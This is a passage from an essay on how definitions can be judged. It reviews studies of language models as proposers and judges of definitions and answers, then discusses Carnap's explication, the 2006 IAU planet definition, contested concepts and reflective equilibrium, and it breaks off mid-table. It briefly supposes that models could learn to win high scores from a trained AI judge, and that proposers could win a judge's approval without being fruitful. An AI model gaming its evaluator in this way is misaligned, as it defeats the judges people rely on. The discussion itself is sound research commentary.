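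Most likely, the first few repairs helped and the later ones mostly answered bad objections. With 21 per cent of counterexamples judged valid, roughly 40 of the 50 repairs in a mixed chain responded to a counterexample that even Opus judged invalid. The resulting definitions look overfitted, and many of the counterexamples they were fitted to were the critics' mistakes.

Some concepts were consistently easier to attack than others. In self-play, 55 per cent of the counterexamples to definitions of "neighbor" were valid, compared with only 12 per cent of those to definitions of "mistake". The paper doesn't compare these results with those of people playing the same game, so it can't show that philosophers would have done better over 50 quick rounds. It also doesn't compare the difficulty of producing a definition with that of judging one. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, might do better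 at either.

### Stating a definition and applying it

Critics and judges both have to work out how a definition applies to a case. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can state a definition can also apply it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy", and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct.

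The models then had to say whether given examples fit the concept, write their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. Even after defining a concept correctly, they misclassified about 28 per cent of the examples, where guessing would misclassify 50 per cent. They also failed 40 per cent of the tasks in both writing and editing. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

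GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When it had to write in that scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme, but when asked whether they rhymed, it correctly said no. Here the model was better at checking than at producing, as the rule of thumb predicts.

In a more systematic test, the models wrote examples and non-examples of each concept and then classified them in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so under 2 per cent of the time. Consistent answers can still be wrong, however, and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on another test in the paper, where models graded their own answers to questions they had written.

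*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, criticises the study for having no human baseline. The study assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, but students often memorise definitions they can't apply. This gap is serious because we don't know how often people who gave the same definitions would fail the tasks. The post still takes the results as some evidence that the models generalise badly.

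The post also claims that the paper doubled its failure rates to make them look worse. The paper did double the classification rate, from about 0.28 to 0.55, so that a rate of 1 would mean random guessing. But the post also halves the writing and editing rates, which the paper hadn't doubled.

Reciting a textbook definition is much easier than producing a new one, so the study is weak evidence of how good models are as Proposers. It is more useful for choosing a Judge, because a model that explains a concept perfectly may still misclassify cases of it.

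Allen (2023), in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, got more encouraging results from GPT-4 in an early attempt to test definitions this way. He gave it three definitions of "planet" and three of "woman". For each concept, he asked it which of 50 positive and 50 negative examples from Wikidata, a public database, satisfied each definition. Its answers agreed with the database at kappas of 0.92 to 0.96. Allen attributed 12 of the 18 errors to the database, which, for example, listed a brown dwarf, a body between a planet and a star in mass, as a planet.

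Of the three definitions of "planet", the astronomers' final definition of 2006 scored best, but the result is suspicious. The definition requires a planet to orbit the Sun, and only eight known bodies satisfy it, yet GPT-4 classified 49 of the 50 listed planets as satisfying it. It presumably treated "the Sun" as "its star", or relied on what it had learned about planets in training. Either way, its answers matched the database partly because it didn't apply the definition as written. A Judge who used GPT-4 to test the definition would have missed its most obvious fault, which is that it excludes planets orbiting other stars.

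### Tasks with known answers

Researchers can measure a judge's mistakes more directly when the correct answers are known. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, exam and logic questions. Each model wrote solutions and judged every model's solutions, including its own, without seeing the correct answers.

Most of the judges were good at accepting correct solutions, but how well they caught wrong ones depended heavily on which model had written them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics solutions from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. If half of the solutions are wrong and the judge accepts every correct one, 76 per cent of the solutions it accepts from Llama-3.1-8B are correct. For Qwen3-32B the figure is 55 per cent, only slightly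 better than the 50 per cent expected without a judge.

According to Zhou and colleagues, weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice. A strong model may make one early mistake and then reason from it consistently. Nobody has shown that definitions have the same problem, but they could well, since a better Proposer should be able to write a wrong definition with fewer visible faults.

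The judges also often seemed to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems their own answer was more likely to be wrong, which may be why they rejected correct solutions more often. A judge that works like this gets little benefit from having a finished solution to check.

The game in *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) comes closer to definitions. A model sees three things that fit a hidden rule, such as three vertebrates when the rule is "they are animals". It then proposes other sets of three, learns whether each fits, and chooses when to guess the rule. Another copy of the same model is given the rule and answers the player.

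The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75 of 100 games. When it acted as the judge, its verdicts matched a human annotator's with a kappa of 0.98. GPT-5-Nano found only 12 per cent of the rules, but its kappas as a judge were 0.81 for examples and 0.72 for guesses. Judging seemed easier than finding, as the analogy requires, but the judging copy already had the rule, like the teacher in Angluin's equivalence queries, whereas a Judge of definitions of "deception" doesn't have the answer.

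The players often failed because they tested only examples that they expected to fit. If the real rule is broader than "vertebrates", a player who guesses "vertebrates" gets a "yes" every time it proposes vertebrates. To discover the mistake, it has to try something else, such as three insects. Models that ran more tests of this second kind found more of the rules. Critics of definitions also need to test cases that fall outside the definition, because cases that satisfy it cannot show that it is too narrow.

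Models often fail to find counterexamples in mathematics too. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) tested models on refuting mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. On the first attempt, the best existing model in the comparison succeeded 25.4 per cent of the time and a specially trained one 49.8 per cent. With nine attempts, the trained model's rate rose only to 54.1 per cent.

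### Newer models as judges of arguments

Researchers have also tested 2026 models on judging conceptual arguments, which is closer to judging definitions than mathematics is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the LMCA benchmark from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It contains 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. A model's score depends on how closely its ratings correlate with those of experts.

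Redwood's researchers estimate that the best achievable correlation is about 0.85. When Drucker and Mahowald's raters scored the importance of each counterexample, correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.23 to 0.52. These figures aren't directly comparable, partly because the benchmark averages the experts' ratings. But the benchmark's raters also worked from a detailed rubric and discussed their large disagreements, which may have made them more consistent. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* reports that they took at least several minutes to rate one argument, and sometimes more than half an hour.

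*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* compares two 2026 models on these ratings, using an error score based on how often the judge ranks arguments in the wrong order. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.050, and the much smaller Qwen 3.6-27B scored 0.100.

Qwen was especially likely to overrate bad arguments when models had written them. Of the arguments that the experts considered almost worthless, it gave at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29 per cent of the model-written ones, but to only 10 per cent of the human-written ones. Fluent writing may have raised the scores. The dataset may also exaggerate the problem, because its creators had used other models to filter the model-written arguments, and the bad ones that passed the filter were more likely to be overrated by a model.

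After training on a few hundred expert ratings, Qwen gave none of these arguments such a high score. So the tendency to accept too much, which Opus 4.5 showed with counterexamples, may be fairly easy to reduce. This result doesn't show whether the trained judge would stay reliable if other models learned to get high scores from it.

### An experiment to compare producing and judging

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Language Models Falsify?* that most benchmarks for language models test whether they can produce solutions. To measure the gap between producing and judging definitions, an experiment would need the same people or models to do both without knowing the answer, and would need to score both tasks on the same scale.

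Invented concepts make this possible. The experimenters could secretly decide that a "tavel" is a promise made for the benefit of someone who doesn't know about it, and use this rule to label several hundred short stories. Each participant would learn the word from 40 labelled stories, without ever seeing the rule, and then do two tasks under the same time limit:

- write a definition of "tavel" in at most 30 words
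- choose the best of four definitions written by other people or models

The score for each task is the share of 300 new stories that the written or chosen definition misclassifies. Suppose that a definition counts as good if it misclassifies fewer than 5 per cent of them, and that each set of four contains exactly one good definition.

The most informative participants are those who wrote bad definitions themselves. If the argument from P versus NP is right, many of them can still recognise a good one. Choosing it about 25 per cent of the time would be no better than guessing. About 70 independent choices would give a good chance of detecting a true success rate of 40 per cent, and at 5 to 30 minutes each, they would take about 6 to 35 hours. A real study would need more choices, because choices about the same word aren't independent. It would also need a group that only judges, to show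 whether writing a definition first makes people better at choosing one.

In another version, a Proposer would write one of the bad definitions in each set and earn money whenever somebody chose it. The experimenters could use increasingly strong models as the Proposer to see whether its bad definitions become harder to spot, as wrong mathematics solutions did.

The experimenters could then repeat the test with ordinary words such as "friend" and "lie", using stories that almost everyone on a large panel judges the same way. If people judge definitions well for invented words but badly for ordinary ones of similar complexity, they probably lack a shared standard for the ordinary words, rather than the ability to compare a definition with cases.

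Hidden labels would also help explain what happened in the counterexample game. The critic should be allowed to pass when it can't find a counterexample, and each new definition should be retested against all the earlier valid counterexamples. If the definitions are improving, they will make fewer errors on the hidden cases as valid counterexamples become rarer. If the critic is too weak, the error rate will stay level, and a better critic will still find faults in the late definitions. If the target is shifting, definitions will start to fail on cases that earlier repairs had fixed.

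This would work for analyses but not for explications, which may change some of the verdicts on purpose.

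## Merits of a definition that show only in use

An explication cannot be judged simply by whether it matches existing classifications of cases, because its author may want to change some of them. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap called the inexact starting concept the explicandum and the concept that replaces it in a theory the explicatum. He judged an explicatum by its similarity to the explicandum, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

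Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, divides explication into two steps. The person explicating a term first uses examples and informal explanations to clarify which concept she means. For instance, she might say that she means "true" as in "true sentence", not as in "true friend". She then gives rules for the new concept in the vocabulary of the theory.

Carnap thought we cannot sensibly ask whether an explication is right. In most scientific problems, both the question and the answer are in exact terms. An explication starts from an inexact concept, so the question is inexact too, and several answers may do about equally well. The Judge should therefore ask whether an explication is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another. The printed digits of a Sudoku determine what counts as a solution, but Carnap's Judge has four criteria, all matters of degree,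 and no rule for combining them.

### Fish without whales

In Carnap's main example, the old concept is the everyday "fish", which once included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a concept Carnap calls Piscis, which Brun simplifies to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". Whales are warm-blooded, so they are not Piscis. Fishmongers can keep the old concept, since the new one is only for zoology.

The Judge can check similarity in an afternoon by going through a list of familiar animals. She will find that trout stay in and whales drop out, and that the simplified definition lets in sea turtles. It is less clear what she should conclude from this. Carnap wrote that "considerable differences are permitted", and that Fish and Piscis "do not even approximately coincide". The new concept only has to be usable in place of the old one where it matters for the theory, so the Judge needs to know what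 the theory is for.

Brun argues that the two concepts may not need to share any cases. Some mathematicians define the number two as the set {∅, {∅}}, and others have used {{∅}}, where ∅ is the set with no members. These are different sets, so they can't both be what people meant by "two" all along. But either works for arithmetic, as long as the other numbers and the rules for adding them are defined to match. The Judge then has to check how well the definition does the old concept's job, which takes a lot of checking if the job is large.

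Exactness is easier to assess when a definition is proposed. The Judge can look for ambiguous words and contradictions, and try some borderline cases. Brun strictly requires freedom from ambiguity and contradiction, but beyond that asks only that the new concept be no vaguer than the old one. De Benedetto (2023) emphasises that how much exactness is enough depends on the task. "Nearly round" is exact enough to classify Jupiter but may not be for an asteroid 700 kilometres across.

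Brun also points out that Piscis would be an improvement even if it were as vague as "fish", because its boundary is in a better place. So exactness, the easiest criterion to check, has little to do with why Carnap's own example succeeded.

The Judge can check part of the simplicity criterion by counting the conditions in the definition. But Carnap also meant the simplicity of the laws that use the concept, and those may not exist yet. Another of his examples is the replacement of "warm" and "cold" by temperature. Anders Celsius proposed his scale in 1742. In degrees Celsius, the law relating the pressure p, volume V and temperature t of an ideal gas is

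pV = nR(t + 273.15),

where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute scale in 1848. If T is the temperature on the modern version of that scale, the law is just pV = nRT. Nobody in 1742 could have counted this against Celsius's scale, because nobody knew the law. Fortunately for the Judge, Carnap used simplicity mainly to choose between explications that were about equally good in other ways.

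### Laws that nobody has found yet

An explicatum is fruitful, in Carnap's sense, if it helps people state many general truths. In an empirical science these are laws, and in logic they are theorems. A zoologist who counts whales as fish can't say that fish have gills. Once she has excluded whales and turtles, she can. ("Fish are cold-blooded" doesn't count, because the new definition makes it true automatically.)

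The Judge can check how well a definition works with the laws that zoologists already know, which may take a few weeks of reading. She can't do this for laws that nobody has found. To learn how many laws Piscis would lead to, she would have to let zoologists use it for years in the research it was meant to guide. The definition would also affect what they found, since they would use it to choose which animals to compare.

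Counting laws isn't enough either, because anyone who knows that fish have gills can add that fish have gills or wings, and so on forever. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, suggest that a fruitful explication lets people discover things that they would have missed, or found only with much more difficulty, using the old concept. This seems closer to what matters, but the Judge would have to compare what people discovered with what they would have discovered otherwise. Brun adds that many of the relevant virtues belong to the theory as a whole. If the theory does well, it can be hard to tell how much the definition contributed.

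The verdict on a definition can also change. Since the middle of the twentieth century, biologists have increasingly wanted each named group to contain an ancestor and all its descendants. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, so any such group that includes both lungfish and salmon also includes cows and whales. In 2015 researchers reported that the opah, a large ocean fish, keeps its whole body warmer than the surrounding water. An eighteenth-century Judge could not have foreseen either problem, however carefully she read the definition. Piscis was still useful for a long time, and "fish" in roughly this sense remains useful in fisheries research.

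### When the criteria conflict

Dutilh Novaes and Reck think that similarity and fruitfulness inevitably conflict. An explicatum has to resemble the old concept, or it is about something else. But it is only worth having if it reveals something the old concept didn't, which requires the two to differ somewhat. They call this the paradox of adequate formalization and treat it as related to Langford's paradox about "brother" and "male sibling". A referee of their article suggested calling it a trade-off instead, but they maintain that the conflict is deeper.

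The referee's description seems better. They explain in a footnote that they mean a mismatch in what the concept can do. A new concept can do more than the old one and still serve the same purpose, as a sharper knife does. "Ends in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8" applies to the same whole numbers as "divisible by two" but is much quicker to use on a long number.

In practice, though, gaining on one criterion often means losing on another. Dutilh Novaes and Reck give the example of Aristotle's theory of argument. The debates in Plato's Academy included arguments by analogy and from examples. Aristotle then defined a deductive argument as one whose conclusion follows necessarily from what the speaker has laid down, which excluded those arguments. His formal system was more exact still, but it covered only arguments with two premises in which every sentence has a form like "All A are B" or "Some A are not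 B". Whether the gain in exactness justified the narrower coverage depends on what the logician wanted to do with the theory.

Brun says there are no exact rules for balancing the criteria, and that usually no single explicatum beats all its competitors. Brun (2026) examines the different ways a single task of explication can have several solutions. A Judge with only a day to decide risks giving most weight to what she can check in a day. A Proposer who is trying to win her approval then has a reason to offer short, exact definitions whether or not they are fruitful.

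### Eight days in Prague

Astronomers faced most of these problems when they had to define "planet". A committee of seven astronomers, writers and historians agreed on a draft, which the IAU (2006) published on 16 August, eight days before its members were to vote in Prague. Under the draft, a planet had to be massive enough for its gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape. "Nature decides whether or not an object is a planet," said Richard Binzel, a member of the committee.

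The draft would have raised the number of planets in the Solar System from nine to 12 by adding Ceres, the largest asteroid; Pluto's moon Charon; and 2003 UB313, a distant body now known as Eris. SpaceNews explained that the draft treated Pluto and Charon as a double planet because their centre of gravity lies outside Pluto. By that reasoning, our Moon could become a planet in a few billion years, because it is slowly moving away from the Earth.

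After several days of argument, the IAU (2006) released a revised definition on the day of the astronomers' vote. It required a planet to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, and put round bodies that hadn't in a separate class of "dwarf planets". It also dropped the draft's word for Pluto-like bodies, "pluton", after objections from geologists, who already used it for a mass of rock formed underground from magma.

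| | Draft of 16 August | Definition adopted on 24 August |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Nearly round through its own gravity; orbits a star; is neither a star nor a satellite of a planet | Nearly round through its own gravity; orbits the Sun; has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit |
| Planets in the Solar System | 12, with about a dozen more candidates | 8 |
| Similarity | Keeps the traditional nine and adds three | Drops Pluto |
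| Exactness | Rough figures for "nearly round" (above 5 × 10²⁰ kg and 800 km across), with borderline cases left to observation | No stated limit for "nearly round" or "cleared" |
| Planets of other stars | Included | Not covered |

The definitions were about equally simple. Similarity was harder to judge than it looks from the table. The adopted definition changed fewer verdicts, but the one it changed was about Pluto, which schoolchildren had been taught for decades was a planet. Few people outside astronomy had any view about 2003 UB313.

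Applying either definition to borderline bodies also required research. The American Astronomical Society's Division for Planetary Sciences noted that Ceres became a dwarf planet based on recently published results about its shape.

The word "cleared" caused no practical difficulty in the Solar System, though it was vague and looked like a weakness because thousands of asteroids share Jupiter's orbit. The astronomer Steven Soter calculated in 2006 that each of the eight planets has thousands of times as much mass as everything else in its orbital zone, excluding its moons, while Pluto and Ceres each have less mass than everything else in their zones. The size of this gap suggested that the astronomers had found a real difference between two kinds of body.

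Members passed the definition of a planet by a majority so large that nobody counted the votes, according to the IAU (2006). A proposal to call the eight planets "classical planets", which would have allowed dwarf planets to be planets too, lost heavily, with 91 votes in favor. Members made Pluto the prototype of a new category by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions, but rejected the name "plutonian objects" for it by 186 to 183.

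The votes show which wording the astronomers in the room preferred, but much of the evidence about which concept would be more useful didn't exist yet. NASA had launched the New Horizons spacecraft towards Pluto only seven months earlier. It arrived in July 2015 and found mountains of water ice, glaciers of frozen nitrogen and signs of recent geological activity. This helped the case for the draft's approach, since it suggested that a small round body can have a geology as interesting as a large planet's. In 2022 the planetary scientist Philip Metzger and colleagues argued that researchers who study such bodies, including round moons, still find it useful to call them planets.

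The condition about clearing an orbit also turned out to be more useful than it looked. In 2015 the astronomer Jean-Luc Margot proposed a test for it that requires only the star's mass and the planet's mass and orbital period. He reported that these were enough to classify 99 per cent of the known planets of other stars. In 2024 Margot and two colleagues proposed replacing the 2006 definition with one that also covers these planets and requires a minimum mass of 10²³ kilograms instead of a round shape.

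Astronomers have learned from nearly two decades of use that restricting the definition of "planet" to bodies that orbit the Sun was inconvenient, and that they could make "cleared" exact. They haven't learned which of the two concepts is better overall, partly because people who study orbits and people who study surfaces want a definition for different purposes.

### Early signs of fruitfulness

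Scientists can't and don't wait decades before adopting a definition. Carnap wrote that zoologists chose Piscis because it "promised to be much more fruitful", so they were relying on early signs. If those signs are reliable, the Judge can use them too.

One good sign is that a definition solves a puzzle that people already had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, gives an example from his own work. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that some plausible principles about evidence imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap's solution was to separate two meanings of "confirm". Evidence E absolutely confirms a hypothesis H if the probability of H given E is above some threshold, such as 90 per cent. It incrementally confirms H if

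P(H | E) > P(H),

which means that E makes H more probable than it was before. A medical test that raises the probability of a disease from 1 to 10 per cent confirms it only in the incremental sense.

Learning that the bus is late makes "the bus is late and the Moon is made of cheese" slightly more probable, because its first part is now certain. The late bus therefore incrementally confirms the combined statement. Evidence that absolutely confirms a statement also absolutely confirms whatever follows from it, since a consequence is at least as probable as the original statement. If "confirms" meant the same thing in both steps, a late bus would confirm that the Moon is made of cheese. The argument fails once the two meanings are separated, because evidence can raise the probability of a combined statement without raising the probability of both parts.

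A Judge can check this in an hour, and it is evidence that the distinction is useful. But in the 1962 preface to the second edition, Carnap admitted that he had not properly kept the two meanings apart in parts of the first edition, even though he had written the definitions himself and exactness was one of his criteria.

Old records can also shorten the wait to see whether a definition is useful. Dutilh Novaes and Reck discuss a formula that the economist Orley Ashenfelter developed to predict the price of mature Bordeaux wine from the weather in the year of the harvest. A good Bordeaux takes many years to mature, but the formula can be tested now on older vintages. It predicts their mature prices much better than their early prices do, which depend largely on expert tasters. A Judge could similarly test a definition of "deception" by checking whether it would have picked out the past cases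 that later did the most harm.

This works because the price of the wine is a known target. Someone who wants a definition to predict one measurable thing can often test it on old data. Carnap's kind of fruitfulness includes discoveries nobody has thought to look for, and there are no records of those.

Early signs that are fairly good can still leave most of the doubt in place. Suppose 10 per cent of proposed definitions turn out to be fruitful. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the fruitful ones solve some existing puzzle in their first year, and that 30 per cent of the others do too. Then the probability that a definition with this early success is fruitful is

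(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 23 per cent.

That is more than twice the original 10 per cent, which is a good reason to spend another year on the definition, though not to stop looking for alternatives. If Proposers learn to aim for early success, so that 60 per cent of unfruitful definitions achieve it, the figure falls to 13 per cent.

### Comparing two definitions

Carnap's question of whether one explication is more satisfactory than another suggests a different approach. Perhaps the Judge can tell which of two definitions is better even if she can't say how good either one is.

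Comparing two definitions saves the Judge work. Within the Solar System, the two definitions of "planet" agree about the eight large planets and about every small, irregular rock. The Judge can ignore those and ask only whether astronomers would do better to count bodies like Pluto and Ceres as planets. If one definition is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one, she doesn't have to decide how much each criterion matters.

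Usually each definition is better at something, and then she does. Suppose three definitions rank as follows:

- similarity: A, then B, then C
- exactness: B, then C, then A
- fruitfulness: C, then A, then B

A Judge who prefers whichever definition wins on more criteria will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If she compares A with B first and the winner with C, she ends up with C. If she starts with B and C, she ends up with A. A Proposer who controls the order can therefore control the result, even if all the Judge's individual rankings are correct.

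The rankings for fruitfulness also depend on discoveries that nobody has made. Comparing two unknown quantities helps only if something is known about the difference between them. The Judge can't take the answer from either definition. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* credits the philosopher Howard Stein with the point that the Judge has to use a language that belongs to neither definition when she asks which is better. For example, "every planet has cleared its orbit" is true by definition under the adopted definition, so it can't count as a discovery in that definition's favour.

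Waiting makes the comparison easier only if people keep using both definitions. Planetary geologists went on grouping bodies by roundness after 2006, so both concepts now have a record. If everyone had switched, the rejected concept would have led to no discoveries, and the Judge couldn't tell whether that was because it was worse or because nobody had tried it. To find out, she would need two groups of researchers to work with different definitions for years, and even then one group might do better because its members were more skilled.

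## Judges who disagree, and definitions that change the judge's standard

In a variant of Sudoku, each of the two long diagonals must also contain every digit once. Most grids that are correct under the ordinary rules break this extra rule. Two people who check the same grid under different rules can reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake, because they are checking solutions to different puzzles.

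The definition of NP rules out both disagreement between judges and changes to the judge's standard. Each problem is defined by a fixed checker V, and replacing V usually changes the problem. V also applies the same rules to every certificate, so no completed Sudoku grid can change V's rules so that a row may contain two 7s.

Definitions have no such fixed checker, because competent judges may apply different standards, and accepting a definition can change a judge's own standard. Taking more care over each case won't remove either problem, because neither comes from random errors in verdicts on cases.

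### Champions without a referee

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagines a bowling game in which several teams compete to be "the champions". The game has no scoring system or referee. The champions are whoever plays best, and every team's supporters think their own team does. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and others on height, swerve or spin. All of them learned to play by imitating the same admired model, which Gallie calls the exemplar. They agree that it shows how to play but disagree about which of its features matter most.

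Gallie thinks some important concepts work like this, including art, democracy and social justice. Calling something by such a name praises it as an achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank differently by importance, and nobody can predict what will count as an achievement of that kind in new circumstances. Each side also knows that others contest its use of the word. Gallie adds two conditions to separate these concepts from words whose users merely confuse two meanings. All sides must accept the authority of the same exemplar, and it must be plausible that their rivalry keeps the exemplar's achievement alive or develops it.

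Gallie observes that such a dispute continues even after everyone sees that different groups use the word for different purposes, because each group insists that its own purpose is the proper one. He also thinks no general principle could decide which use is best. Scientists, by contrast, have accepted methods for choosing between hypotheses, and they eventually reject most theories.

He still thinks a change of allegiance can be justified. A brilliant performance by the fast bowlers may convert a wavering supporter of another team and slightly shake a loyal one. The waverer can have good reasons to convert, given what she already valued, even though the same performance doesn't oblige anyone else to. A judge could likewise have good reasons to accept a definition that another reasonable judge rejects.

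Gallie's argument that no principle settles such disputes rests mostly on the bowling example. People would also disagree for a long time about a word like "democracy" if there were a right answer that was very hard to find.

### Three definitions of democracy

Gallie lists three descriptions of what democracy primarily is:

- A: the power of the majority of citizens to choose and remove governments
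- B: the equal opportunity of all citizens, whatever their race, creed or sex, to reach positions of political leadership
- C: the continuous active participation of citizens in political life at all levels

Suppose three judges have to choose one of these as the definition for a survey of the world's governments. They rank them as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
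| Judge 1 | A | B | C |
| Judge 2 | B | C | A |
| Judge 3 | C | A | B |

Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. So whichever definition the panel adopts, two of its three judges prefer the same alternative. The same cycle arose earlier for a single judge, when she preferred whichever of two definitions did better on most of her three criteria. She could break the cycle by deciding which criterion mattered most to her, but the panel can't do the same because each of its judges has already made that decision.

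Other voting rules don't help here. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, every definition gets three points. If the judges vote on whether each definition is acceptable, the result depends on how strict they are. Every definition loses two to one if each judge accepts only her favourite, and wins two to one if each also accepts her second choice.

Circles like this are fairly uncommon with so few judges and definitions. If three judges ranked three definitions at random, a circle would appear in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6 per cent. The share rises with the number of definitions. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always satisfy a short list of modest conditions. One is that the group's choice between A and B should depend only on how its members rank A against B.

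The panel could vote on countries instead. Suppose judge 1 calls a country democratic exactly when it has feature A, judge 2 when it has B, and judge 3 when it has C. The majority will then call a country democratic exactly when it has at least two of the three features. This definition is clear, and a Proposer could use it to match every one of the panel's verdicts. But all three judges reject it, because each thinks it wrongly excludes countries that have only her own feature and wrongly includes countries that have only the other two.

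### Disputes about how to use a word

These judges may really disagree even if they mean different things by "democracy". Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that people can disagree even when they use a word with different meanings. In one of their examples, Oscar and Callie are cooking together and taste the same chili. Oscar says it is spicy, and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and each may be right by his or her own threshold for "spicy", but they disagree about what the threshold should be. This matters to them because cooks who have agreed to call a dish spicy are less likely to add more spice.

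Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which people argue about how to use a word by using it. Another of their examples is a sports radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Both sides knew which races he had won, so more facts wouldn't have settled it. They were arguing about whether "athlete" should cover horses, probably because they disagreed about whether a horse deserves that kind of praise.

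Their waterboarding example has higher stakes. The United Nations definition of torture covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to punish or to obtain information. A former US Justice Department definition required pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or the permanent impairment of a significant body function. Someone using the UN definition can truly say that waterboarding is torture, and someone using the Justice Department's may be able to truly deny it. They still disagree about which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners.

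A Judge who hears "waterboarding is torture, so your definition is wrong" therefore has to work out what kind of objection it is. If the speaker is reporting how people use the word, the objection is a counterexample to an analysis, and a survey of usage could support it. If she is arguing for how people should use the word, she needs moral or legal reasons, which a survey can't provide. The speaker may not know which she is doing.

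Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that a negotiation over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. This seems right, since two people who both accept the UN definition can still disagree about whether torture is ever permissible, and two people with the same values can argue over a word for convenience. But Plunkett and Sundell need only the weaker claim, repeated in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, that a real disagreement doesn't by itself show that both sides mean the same thing. So even a long and serious argument between two judges is weak evidence that they are applying the same standard.

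### Definitions for a purpose

Perhaps judges could agree if they first said what the definition was for. Haslanger's *Gender and Race* (2000) distinguishes three questions that someone might mean by "What is knowledge?" or "What is gender?" The first is about our existing concept. The second is what kind of thing, if any, our use of the word tracks, which takes empirical research to answer. The third is what the point of having the concept is, and which concept would best serve that purpose.

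Haslanger asks the last question about gender and race in order to fight injustice. Roughly, she defines a woman as someone whom society subordinates because of bodily features, real or imagined, that people take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction, and a man as someone whom society privileges on corresponding grounds. She defines races similarly, but the features are those that people take as evidence of ancestry from a particular region. On her approach, the world alone doesn't determine what gender is, and "it is up to us to decide". She doesn't claim that her definitions are the only acceptable ones.

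An obvious objection to Haslanger's definition is that it implies that a queen whom nobody subordinates would not be a woman, and that a world without sexism would have no women. As counterexamples to an analysis of the ordinary word, these cases are about as good as Gettier's. Haslanger can accept these implications because she set out to revise the ordinary meaning. In a later draft, Haslanger (2013) lists other challenges, including Jennifer Saul's view that gender and race are not hierarchical and the view that race is both biological and social.

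Other critics object that Haslanger's definition excludes trans women whom the people around them don't see as female. This objection is harder for her to set aside because it uses the standard she chose. If the definition is meant to help end injustice, its tendency to marginalise some victims of injustice counts against it, whatever "woman" ordinarily means.

Some philosophers reject the whole approach, saying that concepts serve only to pick things out and that aims such as justice belong to what we then say about those things. But a researcher who agrees with them still has to decide which things to pick out, and a definition that is right for one purpose can be useless for another. A clinic that sends invitations for cervical screening needs to know who has a cervix, while an economist who studies pay discrimination needs to know whom employers treat as women.

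The question "Is this definition correct?" then becomes "Is it correct for this purpose?", which is sometimes a big improvement. The clinic can count how many people with a cervix its definition misses, and two judges with different politics should get the same number. Haslanger's purpose is much harder to use as a test, since judges who want to fight injustice may disagree about what social justice, one of Gallie's contested concepts, requires. Whether a definition is correct for that purpose can then depend on the judge again.

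### Adjusting verdicts to a definition

Even a single judge's standard may change. Someone who was at school in 1990 probably learned that Pluto was a planet, so the 2006 definition conflicted with her verdict. If someone who started school in 2010, and probably learned that Pluto wasn't a planet, tests the definition against her verdicts, Pluto will seem to confirm it, but only because other people accepted the definition before her.

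Philosophers often change their verdicts deliberately, using a method called reflective equilibrium. You start with your judgments about a topic and look for principles that fit them. Where the two conflict, you revise whichever seems less credible, and continue until they fit. Nelson Goodman first proposed the method as a way to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls later named it and used it to defend his theory of justice (Beisbart and Brun, 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). The starting judgments include more than verdicts about cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as allowing judgments "at all levels of generality".

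Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this description into a formal model that a computer can run. They tested it on a network of seven sentences, s1 to s7. The sentences have no subject matter, but we can read them as two definitions of lying and five verdicts on cases.

| Case | Definition 1: saying something you believe is false | Definition 2: saying something in order to deceive |
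|---|---|---|
| Ann says something she believes is false. Nobody knows why. | Lie | No verdict |
| Ben says he didn't eat the cake, though everyone saw him do it and he knows he can't fool anyone. | Lie | Not a lie |
| Cara says something she believes is false in order to deceive. | Lie | Lie |
| Dev says something he believes is true in order to mislead. | Not a lie | Lie |
| Eve says something in order to deceive. Nobody knows whether she believes it. | No verdict | Lie |

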